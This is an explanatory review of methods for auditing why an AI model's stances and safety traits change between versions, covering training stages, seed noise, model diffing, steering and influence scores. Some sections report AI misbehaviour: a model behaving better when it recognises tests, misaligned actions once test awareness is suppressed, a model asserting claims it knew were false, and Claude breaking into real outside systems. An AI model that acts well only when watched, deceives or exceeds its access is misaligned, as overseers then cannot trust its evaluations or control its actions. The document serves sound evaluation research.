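A null test run in one session doesn't cover changes in how a provider runs the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, with reasoning disabled, one component of a model's moral judgements halved in seven weeks although the model identifier stayed the same. The paper could not identify the mechanism. An auditor who can access the models only through a provider's interface should therefore retest the old version on the same day as the new one.

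The matched control is harder to build for news than for medical advice, because the same article can report a miscount and express contempt for the people responsible. One could train one copy of March on neutral reports of the miscount, another on hostile coverage containing the same facts, and a third on unrelated news, with equal amounts of text for the first two. The copies would then be tested with prompts that say the count was correct. If only the copy trained on hostile coverage helps people defy the commission, the slant of the articles is the likely cause. If the copy trained on neutral reports also does so, learning the facts has changed more than the model's knowledge.

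### Which stage of training moves a model's stances?

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it to favour the better of two answers (preference optimisation). *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how each stage affects the positions a model takes on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion.

They asked 550 questions at many checkpoints, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. For a topic $T$ and a stance $s$, the drift between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ is

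$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

where $v(T)_s$ is the average probability of that stance. They also measured how far through a stage the stance first came close to its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, Llama-3-3B's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. On Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share barely moved and support rose by 0.15. Both runs started from the same model, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning data and settings, apart from chance. The datasets lean the same way, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

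Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference optimisation with standard datasets as minimal, which seems to understate some of their own results. On climate change, the SimPO method raised the supportive share by 0.27 and the PPO method raised it by 0.20. Still, the pairs of answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance, so they provide little training signal for changing the model's position.

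The researchers built a dataset of paired answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and found that the effect on the model's stance depended heavily on the training method. When supportive answers were marked as better, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, left it unchanged. The same text can therefore shift a model's stance under one training method and not under another, so an auditor can't infer from the April data alone how far April's stances should have moved.

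This design controls the causes unusually well because it varies the data and the method separately from a common starting point, although it leaves out pretraining. It is less clear that the design measures values. An answer to "Should we stop immigration?" depends on beliefs about what immigration does, and the prompts don't supply any facts. The largest drift, towards neutrality after training on WildChat, may mostly be hedging learned from GPT-3.5.

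Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports some evidence of the same pattern at a much larger scale. It compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that were given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining with the released models, which went through further stages. The two were very similar on tests of refusals, cheating and difficult choices, which suggests that the later stages changed these traits little in Gemini. The paper warns against assuming the same of other model families or future Geminis.

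### Values across model generations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, covered far more models, but with less control. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as security, achievement and tradition. They scored about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey on the same scale. From GPT-2 to GPT-5, and in the Qwen and Llama families, newer models' answers clustered more tightly, and successive releases had different value profiles.

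Successive generations differ in data, size, training recipe and random seed, so this comparison controls for none of them. Part of the tightening may not reflect a change in values. GPT-2 was bad at following instructions, and a model that follows a questionnaire poorly will give scattered answers.

The paper's comparison of pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions is more useful. Both models in a pair share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the later training, though it could be due to the data, the method or chance. Instruction tuning moved the profile in every family, but in different directions. Qwen's profile moved almost straight towards the average human profile, while the profiles of earlier Llama models moved well away from that direction.

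Zhang and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason step by step shifted its value profile without any retraining. Hedonism and achievement increased the most on average. If an older model answers directly and its successor reasons by default, some of the apparent change in values could come from that difference.

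## What have comparisons of released models established?

Researchers who fine-tune a model on bad advice or a false fact about cakes know what a comparison should find, but nobody knows this in advance for a released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a developer's report on the new model's abilities and safety tests, contains the most detailed published attempt at comparing checkpoints of a released model. Anthropic compared an early and a final checkpoint from post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

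### What changed as Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and applied it unchanged to the others. The reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable, so a poor fit to the other checkpoints is unlikely to explain the results. To compare two checkpoints, Anthropic ran both on several sets of text and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

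One set consisted of honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. The feature that rose most on these was "fake or suspicious content", which is active on false statements and made-up terms. A feature for machine-generated text ranked ninth. On other misalignment tests, the top ten also included features for fictional content and discussions of AI safety. The final checkpoint seemed to represent these scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early one did.

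Comparing the same two checkpoints on other text gave quite different results. The activations changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in features for conversation format, such as the colon after the user's turn label. They hardly changed on pretraining documents. An auditor who used only ordinary chat would have concluded that post-training mainly taught the model how a conversation is laid out.

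The honeypot result is the most informative, because Anthropic measured those activations on the prompts alone. On the other misalignment tests, Anthropic included the model's answers, so a feature for fakery could have risen just because the final model wrote more often that the scenario looked like a test. But the top ten features on the honeypot test also included ones for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files. People chose the four features of interest from lists like this one and labeled them by hand.

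On the misalignment tests, the most notable decreases in feature activation were in a feature for mystical, often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as signs that the model's alignment really improved.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

Anthropic also compared models through their outputs, using a method called logit diff amplification. The method exaggerates the change in the logits, the scores for possible next tokens that a model turns into probabilities:

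$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. Setting it to 1 takes another step of the same size away from the old model. In terms of probabilities, for a token $u$,

$$p_{\alpha}(u) \propto p_{\text{new}}(u)\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u)}{p_{\text{old}}(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

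Suppose the old model has a 1% chance of starting a remark about being tested and the new model has a 4% chance. With $\alpha = 1$, the chance rises to about 15%, so a tester needs far fewer samples to notice the behaviour.

Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model said that honeypot scenarios were tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. In one scenario, a company was considering splitting up the monitoring system that the model was running. Sonnet 4.5 started by analysing the costs, while the amplified model started by remarking that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it. On other prompts the amplified model was blunter, sometimes opening with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this bluntness is probably a side effect of reducing sycophancy.

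The value of $\alpha$ is hard to compare across pairs of models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same $\alpha$ produces a different shift for each pair, because it multiplies a different gap. An auditor who used $\alpha = 1$ for March to April and again for April to May would get a smaller shift for the second pair if the models had changed less. The paper suggests also reporting how far the amplified model's probability distribution is from that of the model it started from, as measured by KL divergence.

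The formula also amplifies differences that are due to chance, so its results need a null comparison too.

### Do the features affect behaviour?

To find out whether these representations affect what Sonnet 4.5 does, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Only four came from the comparison of checkpoints. Six were other features that seemed related to fiction or testing. Each of the remaining four was the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing" and one describing an AI in conversation with a user.

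Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypot prompts, and its responses to over 80% of them included a remark that it was being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions. The rate was between 0% and 5% for most directions, and at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength led to no misaligned actions. Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved about 11% of the time.

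The random features serve as a control, because pushing a model's activations hard enough can damage its judgement whatever the direction represents. Steering with them produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 answers, so chance is a poor explanation for the 8–9% rate. But that rate is the highest of 14 results and probably overstates the effect of a typical direction. Anthropic also adjusted the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. It steered the random features as strongly as the ten feature directions, but not necessarily as strongly as the four contrast directions, which it scaled separately. A direction could also represent ethical behaviour as well as awareness of testing. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, given the text that activates the features, but can't rule it out.

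The effect also varied between tests. Suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in scenarios that invited the model to sabotage research, but the rate stayed at zero on a test involving financial crimes.

In longer audits, another AI model invents a situation and plays everyone else in it. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour in these audits, and did so more than suppressing random features. One audit put Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a mine that was polluting villagers' drinking water. Normally, the model said this appeared to be a test and refused to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production and described the poisonings as "a manageable trade-off". In most of the new failures, the model similarly went along with a harmful situation, and it did not start pursuing goals of its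 own.

To see how much the four features matter without steering, Anthropic tried to use their activity to predict which of 1,000 answers from the early checkpoint were misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, so test recognition seems to account for a small part of the variation between answers.

### Better aligned, or better at recognising tests?

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than earlier Claude models on most of these tests. It may be better aligned, in which case it should also behave better in real use. Or it may have become more inclined to treat a scenario as a test and to behave well for that reason, in which case the scores overstate how well it behaves in real use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* emphasised the second explanation. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argued that this isn't the main one, since the model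 also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use and that it had no way of knowing were tests.

Anthropic concludes that both contributed, and its experiments support that. If recognition explained the whole improvement, suppressing it should have brought back the old rate of misbehaviour. On the research sabotage test, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to only a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. The early checkpoint was also more sensitive to suppression than the final one, and on the honeypots some directions pushed the early checkpoint's rate above Sonnet 4's, so something other than recognition must have improved between the two checkpoints.

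The comparison with Sonnet 4 isn't quite fair because Anthropic suppressed test recognition only in Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 might also have behaved worse with its recognition suppressed, which would make Sonnet 4.5's improvement larger than it looks. But the steering may have left some of Sonnet 4.5's recognition intact, in which case its true rate of misbehaviour in realistic conditions could be higher than 8–9%.

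The two explanations may also overlap. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes words like "fraud" more likely, and a less suspicious model may be easier for a real fraudster to use. Some of what looks like test recognition could therefore be suspicion that also protects people outside tests.

None of this establishes why the features rose. Both checkpoints come from after pretraining, so news in the pretraining text can't explain the difference between them. The difference could come from the data and rewards used in post-training, or from chance. One possible cause is that Anthropic had used scenarios closely resembling the honeypots in training. Training on such scenarios could teach a model to behave well, to recognise scenarios of this kind, or both. A matched control trained without them could test this, but Anthropic's comparison included neither such a control nor a second run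 with another seed.

### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the feature comparison for Claude Opus 4.5 and then for Claude Opus 4.6, where the findings were milder. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests during post-training, as did features for scepticism about supernatural claims on sycophancy tests. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active on the agentic misalignment tests, which suggests that the model associated those scenarios less with fiction. Anthropic saw no especially worrying pattern.

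A feature's label can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content rose significantly between checkpoints of one model across many kinds of test, yet Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's audits. These results don't contradict each other, because the audits compared two different models. But anyone who had seen only the feature result would probably have predicted more spiritual behaviour.

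Anthropic also ran steering experiments on Opus 4.6, using directions derived from contrasting prompts rather than the features that had changed. Suppressing one of these directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, mainly cooperation with misuse. On three agentic misalignment tests, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed. For the blackmail test, Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. Steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of awareness in a fairly high share of answers. The near-zero result is therefore only partial evidence about how the model would behave if it believed the blackmail scenario was real.

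Two later cards have no section on model diffing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) uses probes to compare how well models distinguish tests from real use. Fully invented scenarios were separable from real coding sessions in Sonnet 5's activations, but scenarios that Anthropic had built from real sessions were not. Building tests from real use may therefore help more than trying to suppress a model's recognition of tests afterwards.

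The Sonnet 5 card also contains rare evidence about causes. On a test of factual knowledge, the model declined to answer 26.6% of questions, more than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. Anthropic had flagged the second half of the training run as unhealthy and says this may partly explain the results. An outsider with both checkpoints could not have learned about the training problem and could easily have taken the refusals for a new, more cautious disposition.

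Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a change that is easier to classify. One honesty test first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say the opposite. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. Its reasoning identified a claim as false, for example that the moon landing was faked, but it made the claim anyway because the instructions asked for it and the harm seemed low. New or missing knowledge can't explain this. The greater willingness to assert claims it had identified as false is closer to a change in values, although the card doesn't trace it to any part of the training.

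OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o and Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's training stages also compared versions by their behaviour. Anthropic's feature comparisons for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are unusual because they cover the internals of released models.

### Scores from outside the companies

In the best-known comparison by outside researchers, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was correct 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number on the list was prime. A model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite" would show the same drop without having lost any ability. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still measured a fall, from 84% to 51%.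 But always giving the same answer scores 50% on a list that is half primes, so it is still hard to tell whether the model lost an ability or only changed its usual answer.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, made a similar comparison of open models. They tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on truthfulness, fairness and safety, using five tests of 200 questions, each question worded three ways. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, counting rises and falls alike, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score, for instance, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

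For comparison, Fan and colleagues simulated scores without drift. They pooled each test's success rate over the three generations, then drew random scores for models that all had this rate. The simulated scores differed by 2.2 points on average. The researchers use this figure as a rough scale and not as a significance test, because the simulation treats all answers as independent although every model answered the same questions. They had also modified four of the five tests, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters.

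For an auditor there is a further problem, which is that the 2.2 points include no training noise. The Greek fine-tuning study estimated a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4.4$ points between seeds. If scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of one recipe would then differ on average by

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 5.0 \text{ points}$$

Seed noise on these tests could be smaller, but nobody has measured it, so a good part of the 8.0 points might be chance. Fan and colleagues advise attaching a safety score to one checkpoint and repeating the test after each release. The uncertainty about noise doesn't affect this advice, because a change in the score makes the old one out of date even if the change was due to chance.

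An average score can also hide most of the changes in a model's individual answers. If a model goes from 70 to 75 correct answers out of 100, it may have gained five, or gained fifteen and lost ten. Sheng and Lu (2026) study the lost answers in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 answered "howler monkey".

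They wanted to predict such losses without knowing the right answers. One plausible signal is how far the model's internal representation of a question has moved:

$$1-\cos(h_{\text{old}},h_{\text{new}})$$

where $h$ is the last layer's activations. Others include the new model's confidence and how much the probabilities of its answer have changed. For each signal, Sheng and Lu measured how much it improved predictions based on the new model's confidence alone. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, changes in probability helped most often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

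The questions with the largest internal changes may not be the ones where the model got worse. There is less evidence for this in code, since one of the two coding tests had only 10 to 17 lost answers per update.

### A language model as the auditor

Comparing two models' internals takes access and effort. An auditor could instead ask a language model to read both models' answers and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables".

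The rival method also starts from the answers, but it feeds them to a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's text. Kempf and colleagues then had a judge model check every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They recorded how often the behaviour appeared (frequency) and, when it did, how often the hypothesis named the right model (accuracy). The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the language model described behaviour at a more useful level of abstraction. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer one organised information in tables, while the feature method's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the change, finding tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

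For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Someone who ranked hypotheses by frequency could easily have overlooked this safety problem.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The assumption rarely appeared in the model's answers, and a method that examines only answers can't detect a difference that doesn't appear there. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a language model would perform compared with a crosscoder, which analyzes the two models' activations.

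Sonnet 4.5 gives some idea of what examining a model's internals adds. The model wrote that it was being tested on most of the honeypots, and Anthropic had already noticed such remarks becoming more common during training. A language model reading the transcripts would surely have found them. The feature comparison mostly confirmed an existing suspicion, but it was useful because it added evidence that the change was present before the model wrote anything and supplied four directions to steer with.

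### The comparisons side by side

In this table, a causal test is a steering experiment. No row includes a repeated training run with a new seed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Null comparison | Causal test | Causes that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: features of Claude Sonnet 4.5, early and final checkpoints | Pretraining, dictionary, prompts | None for the change in features | Yes, with ten random features as controls | Post-training data, recipe, chance |
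| Anthropic: amplified difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Prompts | None | No | Any |
| Anthropic: features of Claude Opus 4.6 during post-training | Pretraining | None for the change in features | Only on other directions | Post-training data, recipe, chance |
| Anthropic: factual answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and earlier models | Questions | None | No | Any, including the unhealthy training run |
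| Chen, Zaharia and Zou: GPT-4 in March and June 2023 | Questions | None | No | Any |
| Fan and colleagues: four families of open models | Questions, wordings, scoring | Simulated luck on the questions, without training noise | No | Any |
| Sheng and Lu: answers lost in updates of open models | Questions, scoring | None | No | Any |
| Kempf and colleagues: two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Prompts, judge | None | No | Any |

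## What can an auditor do who cannot retrain the model?

Separating the effects of data, recipe and chance takes several training runs for each combination of old or new data with the old or new recipe. Few companies would pay for that with a frontier model. An outside auditor usually can't train the model at all, but cheaper tests can answer parts of the question.

### Short runs from a shared checkpoint

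The company can copy the March checkpoint several times and train each copy briefly, varying the text and the training recipe. A few hundred steps take very little compute compared with pretraining. An auditor who has the weights could try a rough version of this experiment alone, using public news articles in place of the company's data.

All these branches come from one pretraining run, so they can't show how much chance affected that run. This hardly matters if April continues from March, because both models share those chance effects. If the company trained April from scratch, the branches understate the effect of chance. In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, the safety-training seed caused only 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance that were due to chance. Someone who measured only that source would estimate the standard deviation at $\sqrt{19/51}$, or about 61%, of its true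 value, so a change that looked like two standard deviations would really be 1.2.

Short runs can also miss slow changes. Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a branch that stops early may not reach that phase. The auditor should measure distrust at several points along each branch. If distrust is still rising when the branch ends, the branch can show the direction of the effect but not its final size.

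### Repeating the comparison on small models

With small models, an auditor can run every combination with several seeds, including the pretraining that branches leave out. It is hard to know whether the result holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

For ordinary test scores, results from small models often hold for larger ones. *DataDecide* found that whichever of two datasets produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. There is less reason to expect this for traits. The trait-space monitor for emergent misalignment failed on a larger model until the researchers recalibrated it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own safety argument that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

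The auditor can test for this by running the comparison at three model sizes and predicting the result at a fourth before measuring it. An accurate prediction would justify some extrapolation, though not from 1 billion parameters to a frontier model. A positive result at small scale would still show that a month of such news can make a model more distrustful, but a negative result may only mean that the small model was too weak to pick up an attitude from news reports.

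### Estimating the influence of particular documents

Influence methods try to predict what would happen if someone removed certain documents and retrained, without doing the retraining. Many of them start from a single training step. If the model trains on document $z$ at step $t$, its error on a test question $q$ falls by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t,q)\cdot\nabla \ell(\theta_t,z)$$

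where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists how much the error would change with a small change in each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the document also helps with the question. A typical influence score adds up or averages these products over the course of training.

But both gradients depend on $\theta_t$, and so on everything the model has learned by then. The model may learn a lot from the first story about the miscount. By the tenth, it has little left to learn and the gradient is small. If another run uses the same stories in a different order, a different story will get the high score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, show this with images of handwritten digits. They swapped the order of two pictures of the digit 1 and changed nothing else. One picture got a high influence score when the network saw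 it first and a much lower score when it came second.

Averaging over many runs would remove this instability but lose information. Suppose that removing one document always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. The two removals have the same average effect, but someone who retrains once will probably see a benefit only from the first.

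Panda and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, but turn the comparison into a statistical test. Given a measurement from one model, how easily could someone tell whether its training data included the documents? Let $\alpha$ be the chance of wrongly concluding that the documents were missing, and $\beta$ the chance of failing to notice that they were. The influence is

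$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\mu$ is 0, the documents make no detectable difference. If $\mu$ is 1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would miss their absence 74% of the time, and if $\mu$ is 3, about 9% of the time. In general $\mu$ could vary with the chosen $\alpha$. But training consists of a great many small random steps, and the researchers prove that under suitable conditions their combined effect approaches the normal case, in which one value of $\mu$ is enough.

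Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs. f-INE estimates it from checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, it calculates how well the test question's gradient matches the gradients of two random batches of training text, one that includes the suspect documents and one that doesn't. This produces two lists of numbers, and $\mu$ measures how easily one can tell the lists apart. The full procedure also trains a second model and subtracts its values, which makes the numbers in each list less dependent on one another.

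The researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 subtly hostile answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 example answers, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. f-INE placed more than 60% of the Biden examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages the gradient matches. f-INE's scores also varied much less across three runs with different seeds. One planted example was a gentle story about Biden's childhood that ended on a cynical note. LESS scored it close to zero because its two lists had similar averages, but f-INE ranked it in the top tenth because the extreme values differed.

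This would help an auditor decide which April articles to read first, but most of the articles they read would be irrelevant. In the Biden test, the top fifth contained about 220 examples, of which only around 30 were the planted ones about Biden. The measured variation also comes mostly from different moments in one run rather than from different runs, and the three seeds all started from the same pretrained Llama. f-INE also tries many thresholds for telling the lists apart and keeps the largest $\mu$, which will inflate the score even for irrelevant documents, so the auditor should score random groups of ordinary articles as a null comparison.

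f-INE needs the training data and the gradients from many checkpoints, 100 of them in the Llama experiment, so the company would usually have to run it. A high score for the miscount stories would also leave the recipe unexamined, and it wouldn't separate a world change from a pipeline change.

### Giving the old model the new documents

An auditor who can only ask the models questions could try adding April's news articles to the March model's prompt. This is a proposal, not an established method. If the March model then answers as the April model does without the articles, missing information may explain why their original answers differed.

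Suppose 30% of March's answers to the 200 questions express distrust, and 50% of April's do. Adding reports of the miscount to the prompt raises March's share to 48%, which closes nine tenths of the gap. Before concluding that the facts in the reports caused the rise, the auditor needs to test two more versions of the prompt. The first contains equally long and critical reports about a different institution. If those also raise March's share to 48%, the model is probably copying the tone of whatever is in the prompt. The second contains a neutral summary of the miscount. If March's share stays at 30% with the summary, the slant of the original reports matters more than the facts in them.

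The comparison should use the model's answers rather than the feature strength $s$. Articles about distrust will activate a distrust feature while the model reads them, so $s$ could rise even if its answers stayed the same.

If the gap remains, the auditor can conclude much less. The April model may have changed because of its recipe, by chance, or because its values drifted, but the gap may also remain because a prompt imitates training poorly. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, stating a new year in the prompt rarely changed a small model's choice of verb tenses. A few articles can't stand in for the thousands in a month's crawl, and a model may treat documents dated after its training ended as unreliable.

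A closed gap shows that the new information would have been enough to change the answers, which makes it a plausible cause. This doesn't prove that the new information was the actual cause, because the new recipe could have made April more distrustful by about the same amount as the articles in the prompt made March.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | Tests it makes possible | What remains unknown |
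|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Repeated questions, stated facts, new documents in the prompt | Changes that don't show in the answers |
| Output probabilities | Detecting smaller changes with fewer samples, amplifying the difference between versions | Which internal features changed |
| Weights and activations | Similarity scores, crosscoders, trait directions, steering, short branches on public text | What the company changed in training |
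| Intermediate checkpoints | Dating a change, following a feature over time | What happened on that date |
| Training data and logs | Comparing sources and filters, matching a jump to an event; with checkpoints, influence scores | How much repeated runs would vary |

These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked. A company may share its logs but not its weights, and an auditor who has good records but can only use the model normally may be better able to find the cause of a change than one who has every activation and no records.

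METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has often worked with such a mixture. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic employee, and had ten business days of access to the model through an interface that showed its reasoning. It used these to judge how well the model could do AI research. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) relied mainly on its own tests through such an interface. Its tasks weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but a little more information from Anthropic supported its estimate that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

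### Evidence that outsiders can't see

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. This argument applies a judgement about old checkpoints to new ones, so its strength depends on what changed between them.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and some examples in it that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

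Readers of the public version could not have corrected for this, because they couldn't tell whether the missing examples were reassuring. Jurkovic and colleagues had access to the internal report, but they based their review solely on it. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it described, but they couldn't check the underlying records to see whether the description was complete. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they say the publication process did not change their conclusions.

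Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. This access helps the evaluators more than it helps the public. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. That is much better than leaving the evidence out without saying so, but readers have to take the reasoning partly on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different view.

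The problem is probably worse when an auditor is trying to find the cause of a change. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and without training information an auditor can hardly tell the effects of new data from those of a new training recipe. The auditor might be allowed to name the cause but not to show the evidence for it.

A company's own search of its records can also be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. An auditor should therefore ask for a full list of training runs and data changes, not only the ones the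 company thinks are relevant.

### Auditing the monthly assistant

Consider again the assistant whose distrust feature rose from 1.2 in March to 1.9 in April. Suppose the April checkpoint was trained from the March one, the auditor has both, and the company will run short branches on request. All the results below are invented. The easiest tests come first, and each rules out an explanation that could confound the next test's result.

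| Test | Result | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure March again with today's questions, direction and software | 1.2 again | A changed instrument |
| 2. Steer April with the March direction, and compare both models' answers | Steering works; distrustful answers rise from 30% to 50% | A direction that has lost its meaning; a change with no effect on users |
| 3. Train four branches from March on more March text with the old recipe | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Chance in recent training; extra training as such |
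| 4. Tell both models that the count was correct and ask for a letter defying it | Both decline | A large change in willingness to defy the commission |
| 5. Put the new articles, and then a neutral summary, in March's prompt | 48% and 46% distrustful answers | That new information is too weak to matter |
| 6. Train four branches on April text with the old recipe, and four on March text with the new one | Averages of 1.80 and 1.30 | The recipe as the main cause |
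| 7. Repeat the April-text branches without the miscount stories, then without the newly crawled blogs | 1.35 and 1.75 | The blogs as the main cause |

In the third test, the four branches average 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Four runs give only a rough idea of the spread, so the 95% range for a fifth run is wide, from about 0.8 to 1.7. April's 1.9 is outside that range, which gives the auditor good reason to look for a cause beyond chance. If the branches had varied twice as much, the range would have reached 2.2 and included April's result.

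That range also applies only if the auditor chose to study distrust before seeing the results. If the auditor picked distrust because it rose most out of thousands of features, they should compare its rise with the largest rise in each branch, whichever feature that is, because the largest of thousands of random changes can easily look impressive.

In the sixth test, the new text adds 0.55 to the branches' average and the new recipe adds 0.05. Together, these effects predict 1.85 for April, close to the actual 1.9, so there is no sign of a large interaction. After the seventh test, the auditor can report that the miscount stories probably caused most of the rise. Before calling this a change in the world, the auditor would still have to check that March's crawler and filters would have let the same stories through.

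If April had written the letter in the fourth test and March had declined, the auditor should report possible value drift at once, whatever its cause, and check that April had accepted the stated facts. If the branches with the new recipe had averaged 1.8 and those with the new text 1.3, the recipe would be the most likely cause. If both had stayed near 1.25, the cause might be the combination of recipe and text, or the branches might have been too short to show the effect.

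Suppose the company refuses the sixth and seventh tests and keeps its training data confidential. The auditor knows that the rise is real, that chance in recent training is a poor explanation, and that news of the miscount could have produced it, but so could the hostile blogs or the new recipe. The right finding is "cause undetermined". The same is true if the company trained April from scratch and can offer only short branches, because nobody has then measured how much results vary between full training runs.

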